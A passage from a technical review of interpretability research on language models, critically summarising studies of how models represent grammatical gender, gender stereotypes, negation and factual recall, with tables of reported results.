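The effect is largest in the targeted combination each time. In the last row, however, the update also affects masculine nominative nouns about a third as strongly, although they share neither gender nor case with the target.

Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights that each update changes most. For updates that exchange the same two articles in different combinations, the highest overlap between two updates averaged 75% to 90% across models, depending on the articles. It averaged 39% in a control group of updates between combinations with four different articles. They conclude that a purely rule-based account is unlikely to suffice and that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations.

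### Whether spillover means memorization

Spillover can also occur in a model that follows the rule. Suppose a model first computes that a noun is feminine and dative, then selects the article for that combination, then raises the score of "der". The last step can be the same for every combination of gender and case that takes "der". A weight change that favours "der" at this step will affect all of them, even though the model computed gender and case correctly. The gradient shows which small weight changes would raise the article's probability, and these changes can fall outside the part of the model that represents gender.

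Training the small network doesn't prevent this either. The network learns to produce no update when given a gradient from one of the other combinations. But the researchers apply the update for the targeted combination to the whole model, and during training they never measured what that update does elsewhere.

A common last step for "der" and "die" would also explain the shared weights, because two updates that both exchange these words would change many of the same weights. The control group, which covers the feminine and neuter in the accusative and dative, is more informative because the same gender change involves different articles in each case. Changing neuter to feminine means replacing "das" with "die" in the accusative and "dem" with "der" in the dative. If the most affected weights belonged to a general gender mechanism, these two updates should overlap strongly. In GermanBERT,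 no two updates in the control group overlapped by more than 27%.

So the weights that matter most for these updates depend more on the words than on the change of gender. This is evidence against a gender mechanism that dominates the choice of article, but a smaller one could still exist earlier in the model, since a list of the 1,000 most affected of GermanBERT's 109 million weights could easily miss it. Even the 27% overlap is far more than two random lists would have.

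German speakers have to memorize the gender of most nouns, so a model that memorizes "Mond" as masculine is doing what the language requires. If the model also stored the article for each noun and case separately, a change to "der Mond" would not need to affect "mit der Lampe". Spillover suggests that the model shares something between these phrases, although this may be the word "der" and not a grammatical category.

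The effects are also small, with most shifts below one percentage point, partly because Drechsel and colleagues kept the updates weak to avoid general damage to the model. A program assigned the gender and case labels, and about 83% of them were correct in a manual check. The researchers got the same pattern with their cleanest labels, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain the spillover.

The exception is Llama-3.2-3B, where the spillover is missing. The researchers tentatively suggest that larger models may memorize less, but the cause might instead be a classifier they added to Llama. They needed it because Llama processes text from left to right and can't use a noun to predict the article before it. The classifier averages the model's activity over the five tokens after the gap and picks one of the six articles.

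Invented nouns would test for memorization more directly. If a model sees a new noun once with "die" in the nominative and then prefers "der" in the dative, it can't have memorized the phrase. Drechsel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models handled the forms of invented words unevenly.

German articles could also provide the control that was impossible for pronouns. A researcher could learn a direction that changes masculine to feminine in the nominative, where "der" becomes "die", and test it in the dative, where "dem" becomes "der". A real gender direction would have to make "der" less probable in the nominative and more probable in the dative, which a direction that only promotes or suppresses particular words could not do.

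### Grammar or people

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, by Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), was an early attempt to isolate grammatical gender in ordinary text. They studied Spanish and multilingual versions of three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They took Spanish sentences from existing collections, rather than writing sentence pairs from templates, and changed the gender of one noun. A program then adjusted the words that agree with it, so "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) became "la programadora talentosa". A native speaker judged 76% of a sample of the gender changes to be correct.

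An ordinary probe that predicted gender from the representation of a whole sentence was over 90% accurate on the original sentences but only about 60% accurate once the changed versions from these pairs were included. The original probe had apparently relied on other content that tends to occur with masculine or feminine nouns. Some of the drop might simply reflect how common each gender is. The training sentences have three to five times as many masculine nouns as feminine ones, and at those proportions always answering "masculine" would be at least 75% accurate, compared with 50% when both versions of every sentence are included.

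The method works only for nouns that refer to people or animals. "Puente" (bridge) is always masculine, so a sentence containing it has no feminine version for comparison. The comparison therefore changes two things at once, because "programadora" is grammatically feminine and also refers to a woman.

The study found signs that the noun's gender affected more than agreement. The researchers hid the adjective and compared its probability in the masculine and feminine versions of a sentence. For adjectives that change with gender, they added the probabilities of both forms. RoBERTa gave "hermoso/hermosa" (beautiful) a higher probability with feminine nouns and "racional" (rational) a higher one with masculine nouns. "Racional" has the same form for both genders, so agreement can't explain the difference.

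In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) started from nouns for things instead. They collected nearly 6,000 such nouns per language in Spanish and French, put them into neutral template sentences and subtracted the average vector for one gender from the average for the other. They then looked for directions whose removal hides the gender of these nouns but preserves the difference between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" (actress). The difference between the averages from the template sentences did better than trained classifiers.

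Nouns for things are the right nouns to use when looking for a grammatical gender direction. But the templates contain articles that agree with the noun, and the models in this study process the whole sentence, so the vector for "mesa" (table) may contain information copied from "la". The direction could therefore represent the neighbouring article rather than the noun's own gender. The study measures distances between vectors, which does not show whether the models use the direction to choose an article.

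### Facts and stereotypes

English has almost no grammatical gender, which makes it easier to separate what a word means from what people assume. "The woman is nice, isn't" should continue with "she" because of the meaning of "woman". If a model also predicts "she" after "The nurse is nice, isn't", the prediction reflects a stereotype. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a set of such prompts and studied Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, using 6,992 examples. Some prompts ask for a pronoun and others for a gender, as in "The nurse identifies as".

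For each kind of prompt, they searched for the smallest circuit that recovers at least 80% of the model's behaviour. They estimated the importance of each connection with integrated gradients. Then they tested each circuit on the other prompts.

In Llama, the circuit found with stereotypical prompts, such as "The nurse identifies as", fully recovered the model's performance on factual prompts, such as "She identifies as". Circuits found with factual prompts also worked on stereotypical ones. Veloso and Schütze conclude that the model's factual knowledge of gender and its stereotypes are severely entangled.

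As with German articles, part of the sharing may come from the last step. "The nurse identifies as" and "She identifies as" have the same answer, so a circuit for either prompt must include whatever raises the score of "female", even if the earlier steps differ. Circuits did transfer better between prompts with the same kind of answer. Circuits that predict a gender had an average faithfulness of 77% on other prompts answered with a gender and 73% on prompts answered with a pronoun. The small gap suggests that the circuits share more than the last step.

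One neuron in Olmo's last layer could be an example of a last step shared by different kinds of gender evidence. It was among the important neurons for pronouns whether the evidence was a name, a word like "woman" or "sister", or a stereotyped profession. Read with the logit lens, it separates words such as "handsome" and "Brothers" from "she", "her" and "woman".

The researchers also removed the neurons with the most influence on stereotypical gender predictions by setting their activations to zero. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B divided its probability, in percent, among the expected answer, the opposite gender and a neutral answer such as "they" or "person".

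| Neurons removed | Stereotype prompts (expected / opposite / neutral) | Factual prompts (expected / opposite / neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7 / 28.9 / 3.4 | 91.5 / 7.2 / 1.3 |
| 10 | 63.6 / 26.4 / 10.0 | 90.1 / 7.9 / 2.0 |
| 50 | 47.0 / 23.8 / 29.2 | 79.9 / 12.4 / 7.8 |

Removing 50 neurons lowered the probability of the expected answer by 20.6 points on stereotype prompts and 11.6 points on factual ones. Judged on stereotype prompts alone, this would look like a success, but the model had also become worse at completing factual sentences about women and men. The drop was almost twice as large on stereotype prompts, so stereotypes and facts don't depend equally on these neurons. On stereotype prompts, the lost probability moved to neutral answers, while on factual prompts the wrong gender gained almost as much as the neutral answer.

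Marks and colleagues got a more encouraging result, but on an easier problem. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training set, all professors were men and all nurses were women. On a balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession only 62% of the time and their gender 87% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender.

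They then searched for the SAE features that influenced the classifier, judged by hand which ones concerned gender and removed those. The classifier's accuracy on profession rose to about 89%, and its agreement with gender fell to 54%, close to chance. Retraining the classifier on the same biased biographies, with the gender features still removed, raised its accuracy on profession to 93%. A classifier trained on balanced biographies was no more accurate.

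So in this model, SAE features separate gender from profession well enough that a person can find and remove one without destroying the other. But the classifier's task doesn't require information about gender, so the experiment could remove facts and stereotypes together, whereas Veloso and Schütze looked for a way to remove stereotypes and keep the facts. Like the probe ablations by Brinkmann and colleagues, the experiment also does not test the model's own output.

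### When a pronoun decides the article

In translation from English, the gender of a single word can depend on grammar, facts about the person and stereotypes. In "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room", "he" refers to the housekeeper, so an Italian translation needs a masculine article and noun. A translator that follows the stereotype will instead write the feminine "la governante". Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, used 1,582 pairs of such sentences, which differ only in "he" or "she".

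They tested three models trained for translation: TowerInstruct (7 billion parameters), GemmaX2 (9 billion) and TowerPlus (9 billion). The base models got both sentences of a pair right in only 10% to 24% of cases, while the translation models did so in 33% to 87%, depending on the model and target language. When "they" replaced the pronoun, the translation models still chose masculine forms 69% to 93% of the time. TowerPlus had the strongest masculine preference but was also the best at following the pronoun, so training apparently enabled it to override its masculine default without weakening that default.

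To find out how the pronoun affects the article, the researchers ranked attention heads by how much attention they pay to the pronoun while the model writes the noun phrase for the profession. They then set the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero. They used only sentence pairs that the model had translated correctly, and measured how often its preferred article changed to the wrong gender. German was unsuitable for this test because "der" can be masculine or feminine.

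The table gives the share of articles that changed, in percent, first for feminine and then for masculine sentences.

| Model | Italian | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 74.3 / 9.5 | 79.1 / 4.3 | 74.7 / 6.2 |
| GemmaX2 | 49.6 / 8.2 | 51.9 / 8.1 | 51.1 / 5.0 |
| TowerPlus | 27.2 / 0.6 | 27.8 / 1.4 | 19.2 / 0.6 |

These changes required removing 4 to 17 heads, less than 3% of each model's total. Removing up to 20 random heads had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models use these heads to choose feminine articles. In TowerPlus, most feminine articles stayed feminine, so other parts of that model must also carry information from the pronoun.

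Manna and colleagues describe the heads as particularly responsive to feminine signals and suggest that they correct a masculine default. Jumelet and colleagues, who found the singular default in an LSTM, also reported a masculine default. But the table would show the same difference between feminine and masculine sentences if the heads carried information about both genders. Removing them would leave the model with its default, so masculine articles would stay correct and feminine ones would change.

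Activation patching could separate these explanations. The researcher would translate the sentence with "they" but replace the heads' output with their output from the sentence with "he". If the masculine article became more probable, that would show that the heads carry masculine information too. Sentences about professions that the model treats as feminine by default would suit this test best, because the masculine article's probability would have room to rise. Existing results suggest that such stereotypes matter. Without the heads, articles changed more often when the correct gender went against the stereotype for the profession, in both feminine and masculine sentences.

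## Negation

A model can't handle "not" by adding a fixed contribution to the scores, because the word favours no answer by itself. Suppose "amphibian" raises the score of "frog" relative to "dog" by 4, and "mammal" lowers it by 4. For the model to complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "dog", "not" would have to contribute less than −4. For it to complete "An animal that is not a mammal is a" with "frog", "not" would have to contribute more than 4. No single number meets both conditions, so "not" and the negated phrase have to interact somewhere inside the model.

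Zhou and colleagues compare two ways a model could process phrases of the form "X that is not Y". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of words for X, then lowers the scores of those that are Y. Under the construction hypothesis, it first builds a representation of "not Y", which then raises the scores of suitable answers. For instance, "not a gas" might become a vector that raises the scores of solids and liquids. Earlier interpretability work found attention heads that lower the scores of the words they attend to, which fits the suppression hypothesis. Some research on how the human brain handles negation fits the construction hypothesis better.

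### Sensitive to "not" but often wrong

The study uses 648 pairs of prompts, made from 162 questions in four wordings each. One prompt in each pair is negated, as in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the other has "indeed" in place of "not". This keeps the two prompts the same length, but the pairs therefore compare "not" with another added word rather than with no added word. Each prompt has its own answer, such as "dog" for the negated prompt and "frog" for the other.

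Let d be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". The model gets the negated prompt right if d is above zero and the positive prompt right if d is below zero. Sensitivity is the share of prompt pairs in which d is higher on the negated prompt than on the positive one. If d is −6 after "indeed" and −1 after "not", the pair counts towards sensitivity, although the model still gives "frog" a higher logit than "dog" when the correct answer is an animal that is not an amphibian.

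The table gives results in percent for six models with around 7 billion parameters, none of them trained as chat assistants. The last column is from an experiment, described below, that blocks attention in the later layers.

| Model | Accuracy, positive | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, with late attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
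| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Adding "not" moves the models' scores in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, but the models choose the right answer to a negated prompt only about half the time, as they would by guessing. They therefore respond to negation, but often too weakly to change which answer scores highest. Averaging over several possible answers for each prompt raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 53% and 64%, still far below 95%.

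Sensitivity is a lenient measure because any increase in d counts. It would also be high if "not" merely made the model less certain. Because the models prefer "frog" on nearly all positive prompts, halving d, say from −6 to −3, would count as a correct response in nearly every pair. But lower certainty can't fully explain the results, because it would never push d past zero, and the models' preference switches in roughly half of the pairs.

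Training checkpoints of OLMo-2 also provide evidence against guessing. The model's accuracy on negated prompts first drops steeply, then rises and levels off, while the model is sensitive to negation from an early stage. Zhou and colleagues infer that the model learns early to favour the positive answer, and that this bias competes with what it learns about "not".

### Blocking late attention

To find the source of the bias, the researchers used a method they call attention sinking. From a chosen layer onwards, the last token can attend only to itself and to the first token of the input, a marker that carries no information about the question. This is equivalent to attention knockout for every other position. The heads can no longer move information from "not" or "amphibian" to the last token, but the MLPs still process the information already there. The researchers expect the method to disrupt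 the model only slightly, because the last token already gives 64% to 80% of its attention to these two positions.

Blocking attention from layer 17 of 32 onward worked best for Llama-3.1-8B, raising its accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The other models gained 8 to 21 percentage points, and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the model. By that layer, accuracy on positive prompts was already close to its final value. The late attention heads apparently promote words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the prompt negates it, which does little harm on positive prompts but a lot on negated ones.

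The researchers tried every layer and chose the best one using the same prompts on which they report accuracy, so the gains are somewhat inflated. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and measuring accuracy on the rest would correct this. Even with the best layer, the model answers about a third of the negated prompts incorrectly, so the shortcut heads cause only some of the errors.

### From "not" to an answer in Llama-3.1-8B

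After separating out the shortcut, Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B gets from "not" to an answer. They started at the last token of the negated phrase, here "amphibian". By layer 4, a linear classifier on the residual stream at that token distinguished negated from positive prompts almost perfectly, so early attention heads must have moved some information there from the preceding words. But the positive prompts contain "indeed", so the classifier could be detecting that word as much as "not". Using positive prompts with various other adverbs would rule this out.

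The information then has to reach the last token of the prompt. The researchers blocked attention at that token, a few layers at a time. Blocking it around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, blocking it around layer 17 improved accuracy, and blocking it in much later layers changed little. Path patching with attention outputs from the positive prompts also pointed to the layers around 14. In Mistral-7B, both methods again pointed to middle layers.

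To see what this attention contributes, they applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 and listed the ten words that each output promoted most. For "not a gas", the list included "solid", and for places not near the ocean, it included "inland". Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether any listed word was related to "not Y", and found at least one in more than 80% of the examples. Among the words that the outputs suppressed most, it found words related to Y in more than 30% of the examples. Both percentages peaked at layer 14. The researchers conclude that the model both constructs a representation of "not Y" and suppresses Y, and that construction is more important.

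The location of the peak is good evidence, because it agrees with the blocking experiments. The comparison between 80% and 30% is weaker evidence. With ten words from each of nine layers, every example has 90 chances of a match, and "not Y" is usually a much broader category than Y. If Y is "in Asia", the names of four or five other continents and all their countries would count as matches for "not Y". The judging was also lenient. The example in the judge's instructions accepts "Remaining" as related to "not biodegradable", on the grounds that it could refer to something that doesn't decompose.

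Some of the matches might not depend on negation. "Gas" and "solid" often occur together, so attention to "gas" could promote "solid" in the positive prompt too. Running the same count on the positive prompts would show how many matches depend on "not".

### Thirteen features

The last step leads from the attention output to a particular answer. To find the components responsible, the researchers subtracted the wrong answer's output vector from the right answer's and measured how much each MLP contributes along the resulting direction. They then subtracted the MLP's contribution in a baseline, either the positive prompt or the negated prompt with attention blocked. The MLPs that ranked high in both comparisons are roughly in layers 17 to 25. The researchers used existing SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B to split these MLPs' outputs into features, and scored each feature in the same way.

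They inspected about 20 examples by hand, with around 50 features each. In 8 examples, they found a total of 13 features that clearly promoted words fitting "not Y". In the others, the features had no clear meaning or the SAE's error term accounted for the whole effect. So the SAE evidence covers fewer than half the examples in a very small sample, and only about one in eighty of the inspected features was interpretable.

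These features are also weak evidence about negation itself. For operating systems that are not open source, one feature in layer 21 promotes "Win", "Windows" and ".exe". For things that are not gases at room temperature, a feature in layer 22 promotes "metal", "silver" and "metallic". The Windows feature is probably active in many texts about Windows, most of which don't contain "not". The researchers found features for answers, which appear after the model has processed the negation. They ranked the features by calculated contribution but did not report removing them, which would be needed to show that the model's choice depends on them.

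### Excluding a single answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found less construction than the previous study did. They asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city but Madrid is a correct answer. Their 105,048 pairs of ordinary and negated questions cover facts, reasoning and images. They counted how often a model that had answered the ordinary question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

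Averaged over the sets of questions, the rate at which models repeated the answer ranged from 37% for Gemma-3-27B to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna (52%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (40%), did better than most of the open models but still repeated the answer often, so the problem isn't confined to small open models. Some of these errors may occur because the questions are strange, and a reader could easily take them for typing mistakes. When the models changed their answer, they almost always stayed within the right category, for example by replacing one city with another.

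Information from "not" takes a similar route through Gemma-3-12B and Llama. In Gemma, it first moves to the words that define the category, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11. It then moves from those and other words to the last token, mostly in layers 22 to 25. The direct path from "not" to the last token has hardly any effect.

Yoon and colleagues also found a direction for negation at the last token by taking the average difference between negated and ordinary prompts. Subtracting it at layer 24 of Gemma-3-12B restored the original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the subtraction. The same procedure had no effect at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 14, in a slightly different test on factual questions, it moved Llama's preference between the two answers 21% of the way back. Layer 14 is close to where Zhou and colleagues located the key attention. The subtraction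 probably failed at layer 24 because Llama has already used the negation signal by then. Someone who tested only that layer would have concluded that Llama has no such direction.

The processing after the signal looks more like suppression. In the ordinary question, some heads of Gemma-3-12B attend to "Spain" and support "Madrid". Under negation these heads attend to "Spain" less, and the attention of one falls from 36% to 9% when the model succeeds in changing its answer. Other heads support the category as a whole, and a set of MLP neurons supports particular members of it, such as "Paris". Restoring five heads to their values from the ordinary question moved the preference 21% of the way back to the original answer, and restoring 256 neurons moved it 25%. Restoring random heads and neurons moved it about 2% and 0.1%.

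The neurons tend to favour the same few candidates in a category, whatever answer the question excludes, so they do not really select an alternative to Madrid. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to negation, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 on average and that of the alternative fell by 1.1, so the alternative became more likely only relative to the original.

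These results may be compatible with the construction found in the other study. "Not a gas" has a familiar meaning, close to "solid or liquid", that a model could learn to represent, but "not the capital of Spain" applies to thousands of cities that have little in common except that they aren't Madrid. How much a model constructs may therefore depend on whether the negated phrase has a natural opposite. One could test this within a single model by comparing phrases like "not a gas" with phrases like "not oxygen".

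The two studies also explain errors differently. Yoon and colleagues found that negation still causes the same changes when the model repeats its original answer, but the changes are smaller. In these cases, attention to words like "Spain" falls only from 38% to 17%. Doubling the neurons' response corrected 41% of the repeated answers, whereas removing what selected heads take from such words corrected only 5%. Models also repeated the original answer more often when it was the one they generally favour under negation. For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" whenever a question excludes a capital will do badly on "What is not the capital of France?"

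Both accounts fit the gap between sensitivity and accuracy, since support for the original answer can win because late heads add to it or because the correction was weak to begin with. A training experiment on Gemma-3-12B supports the second possibility. If z and z′ are the logits for the ordinary and the negated question, the researchers trained the model on the negated question towards

z + β(z′ − z),

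where β is at least 1 and generally just large enough for another answer to win by a set margin. This exaggerates the model's own response to "not" without specifying a correct answer. After training on one set of factual questions, the share of changed answers on the other five sets rose from 47% to 85%, and the new answers still belonged to the right category in 98% of cases. The untrained model's response must therefore have pointed in a useful direction, even where it was too weak.

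### Attention heads in GPT-2

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) looked for single attention heads that handle negation in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences, then replaced each head's output in the negated sentence with its output from the affirmative one. The heads with the largest effects were in layers 4 to 6, led by head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4. These layers are at about the same relative depth as the key layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

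It is harder to say what these heads do, because of how the study scores negation. The score compares the probability of one target word t after both versions of a sentence:

score = ln P(t | affirmative) − ln P(t | negated).

Al Mofael and colleagues count a negative score as correct and a positive one as a failure. That makes sense if t is a word that should follow only the negated version. But if t is "Paris" and the sentences begin "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", a model that understands negation should give a positive score. All the capital-city sentences had positive scores, and the researchers counted them all as failures.

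The interventions change only the run on the negated sentence, so a higher score means that the target word t has become less probable there. On sentences about abilities, such as "cannot jump", setting the top heads to zero raised the score for all five forms tested ("can't", "cannot", "does not", "doesn't" and "never"). Setting random heads to zero had no clear effect. The top heads evidently affect what GPT-2 predicts after a negation. Whether they improve or worsen the prediction depends on whether t was a correct continuation.

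On xNot360, a separate set of 360 sentence pairs, removing the same heads had the opposite effect, lowering the average score from 0.762 to 0.755. The researchers suggest that removal helps on their own template sentences because the heads push towards affirmative statements there, and hurts on natural text because the heads respond to words like "not". But by their scoring convention, removal hurt on the templates and helped on xNot360.

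The reversal may not need an explanation of this kind. A change of 0.007 in the score means that the target word's probability rose by 0.7% of its previous value. The researchers chose the heads using sentences about abilities, and the heads seem to have almost no effect on more varied sentences. We can learn little about their function from the sign of such a small change.

### Truth directions and the word "not"

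Other work studies complete statements. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and adding "not" makes it false. Several groups have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that one such probe, trained without negated statements, failed on sentences with "not". It had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

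a = μ + τ g + τp h,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector h points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. The product τp has a simple meaning, because it is 1 whenever the statement would be true without its "not". "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have τp = 1. So h represents whether Paris and France belong together, and g represents whether the whole statement is true once "not" has done its work.

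The formula also predicts when a probe will fail. Among affirmative statements, the average difference between true and false is 2(g + h), and among negated ones it is 2(g − h). If a probe uses g + h as its direction, true and false negated statements differ along it by

2(g + h)·(g − h) = 2(‖g‖² − ‖h‖²).

The probe also works on negated statements if g is longer than h. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if h is longer, it gets the answers backwards.

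All three cases occur in the same model, at different layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probe ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. At layer 7, h explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and g about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, g came to explain more than h, and the probe began to work on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues had studied the closely related Llama-3-8B at layer 12, where the two directions happen to be balanced.

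Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage and not a general property of truth in these models. The formula can still describe the other layers, with different lengths for g and h. It also explains what Marks and Tegmark (2023) saw in Llama-2-13B in *The Geometry of Truth*. In early layers, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions then become perpendicular and finally line up, as g + h and g − h do when g grows relative to h.

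Some disagreement about these probes may therefore come from the choice of layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes that probes fail under negation and proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It compares several Llama models, each at the one layer chosen as best, so a difference between two models could reflect how much of the processing of "not" each has completed by that layer. The formula is also limited because it treats true and false as equal shifts in opposite directions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate directions for true and false in 16 models and found that they are not exact opposites.

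The growth of g suggests that the model combines "not" with the rest of the statement over the first half of its layers. A readable g alone is weak evidence, since even random networks can make combinations of their inputs readable. Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations. Their prompts listed statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, with the last label left for the model to fill in. They added a truth direction to the activations at the end of a false statement and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the one it gives for true statements, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete change.

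In Llama-2-13B, a difference in means scored 0.77 when computed from city statements and 0.85 when their negations were included. For logistic probes, including the negations raised the score from 0.13 to 0.33. Negated examples thus help to find a direction that the model uses. But the test statements were translations without "not", such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", so the experiment doesn't show that the direction controls how the model judges negated statements. A sharper test would be to add h, which should push affirmative statements towards TRUE and negated ones towards FALSE if the model relies on it.

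Judging whether a statement is true is also a different task from completing one. Llama-2-70B represents the difference between true and false negated statements, yet it gives "France" a higher probability than any other country as the continuation of "The city of Paris is not in". So a truth direction that also works on negated statements doesn't imply that the model will write correct negated sentences.

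### Other forms of negation

Most of these results concern "not". Yoon and colleagues also included "n't", "never" and "by no means", and found that "never" often changes more than intended. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" is about all times, while the original question is about the present. They discarded questions in which the negation had changed the meaning in an unintended way, and 84% of these contained "never". Minimal pairs built with "never" therefore need checking for such changes.

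Zhou and colleagues did not study "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody", which models may process differently from the forms they did study. A model may have learned "unhappy" as a single word, without combining "un-" and "happy". Newly coined words such as "unzoomable" would better test whether it can apply "un-" to a meaning. "Seldom" makes something less frequent without excluding it, so a prompt about birds that seldom fly has no clearly wrong answers, which makes accuracy hard to define. "Nobody" negates a whole sentence from the subject position, often many words before the model has to use the negation.

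The swap between "No athlete" and "The athlete" in Pythia-1B changed whether the model continued with "any" or "some". This is close to a test of "nobody", but the choice between "any" and "some" is grammatical. A model could get it right by detecting a negative word, without determining what the sentence denies.

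## Factual recall

GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The answer comes from the weights, so it must enter the residual stream at some layer and token position. Much of the research on factual recall has tried to find that layer and position.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs. In the first run the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store every activation. In the second they add strong random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gives a wrong answer. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one activation to its value from the first run. The indirect effect of that activation is

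P("Seattle" with the activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise only).

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token (for example, " Needle") in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 of those points. The words "is in downtown" come after " Needle", so the residual stream at that token can't reflect which fact about the Space Needle the prompt requires.

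Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. The researchers then restored early states at " Needle" while holding the MLPs there at their values from the noisy run. This removed the effect of restoring the earliest states, but holding the attention layers fixed did not. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt.

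The noise makes this result harder to interpret because it removes everything about the subject, including that it is a tower in the United States. A state that restores the answer may contain the fact, or only enough of the name for later layers to look the fact up. Patching from "The Eiffel Tower is in downtown" would replace one recognisable landmark with another, which is closer to a minimal pair.

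### From subject to answer in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how the information travels. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 1,200 prompts each that the model completes correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". Their account has three steps:

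1. Early MLPs enrich the subject's last token with information about the subject.
2. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads at the last token use the relation to extract the answer from the enriched subject.

Information about the relation seems to reach the last token before information about the subject. The evidence comes from attention knockout, which stops the last token from attending to chosen positions. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

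To study the enrichment, the researchers applied the logit lens to the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-scoring words, and measured what share of them occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that token to zero lowered the share in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

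This measure captures related words, which are not necessarily facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words in GPT-2 XL include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The MLPs may therefore add a general association with South-East Asia along with facts about Sukarno.

For the third step, Geva and colleagues looked for layers where the model's final answer ranks first when the logit lens is applied to the attention output at the last token. GPT-2 XL had at least one such layer for 68.2% of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other words reduced it to 31.5%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average when read directly from the subject's token, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent word there.

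The account leaves a good part of recall unexplained. In nearly a third of prompts, no attention layer ranked the answer first. When the last token could read only itself and the subject's last token, an attention layer ranked the answer first in just 44.4% of prompts, so other positions also contribute. Attention heads, like MLPs, also hold facts in their weights. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, a head's weights linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer.

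### Adding up partial answers

The third step implies that the relation determines what the heads take from the subject. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that much of recall is simpler. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B, on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". For each attention head, they calculated how much its output adds directly to the logit of "Italy", then split this contribution by the tokens the head attends to.

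Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation, and they promote words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads get at least ten times as much from the relation as from the subject, and they promote many countries. Mixed heads draw on both, and the MLPs also promote words that fit the relation. The following scores are invented.

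| Part of the model | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

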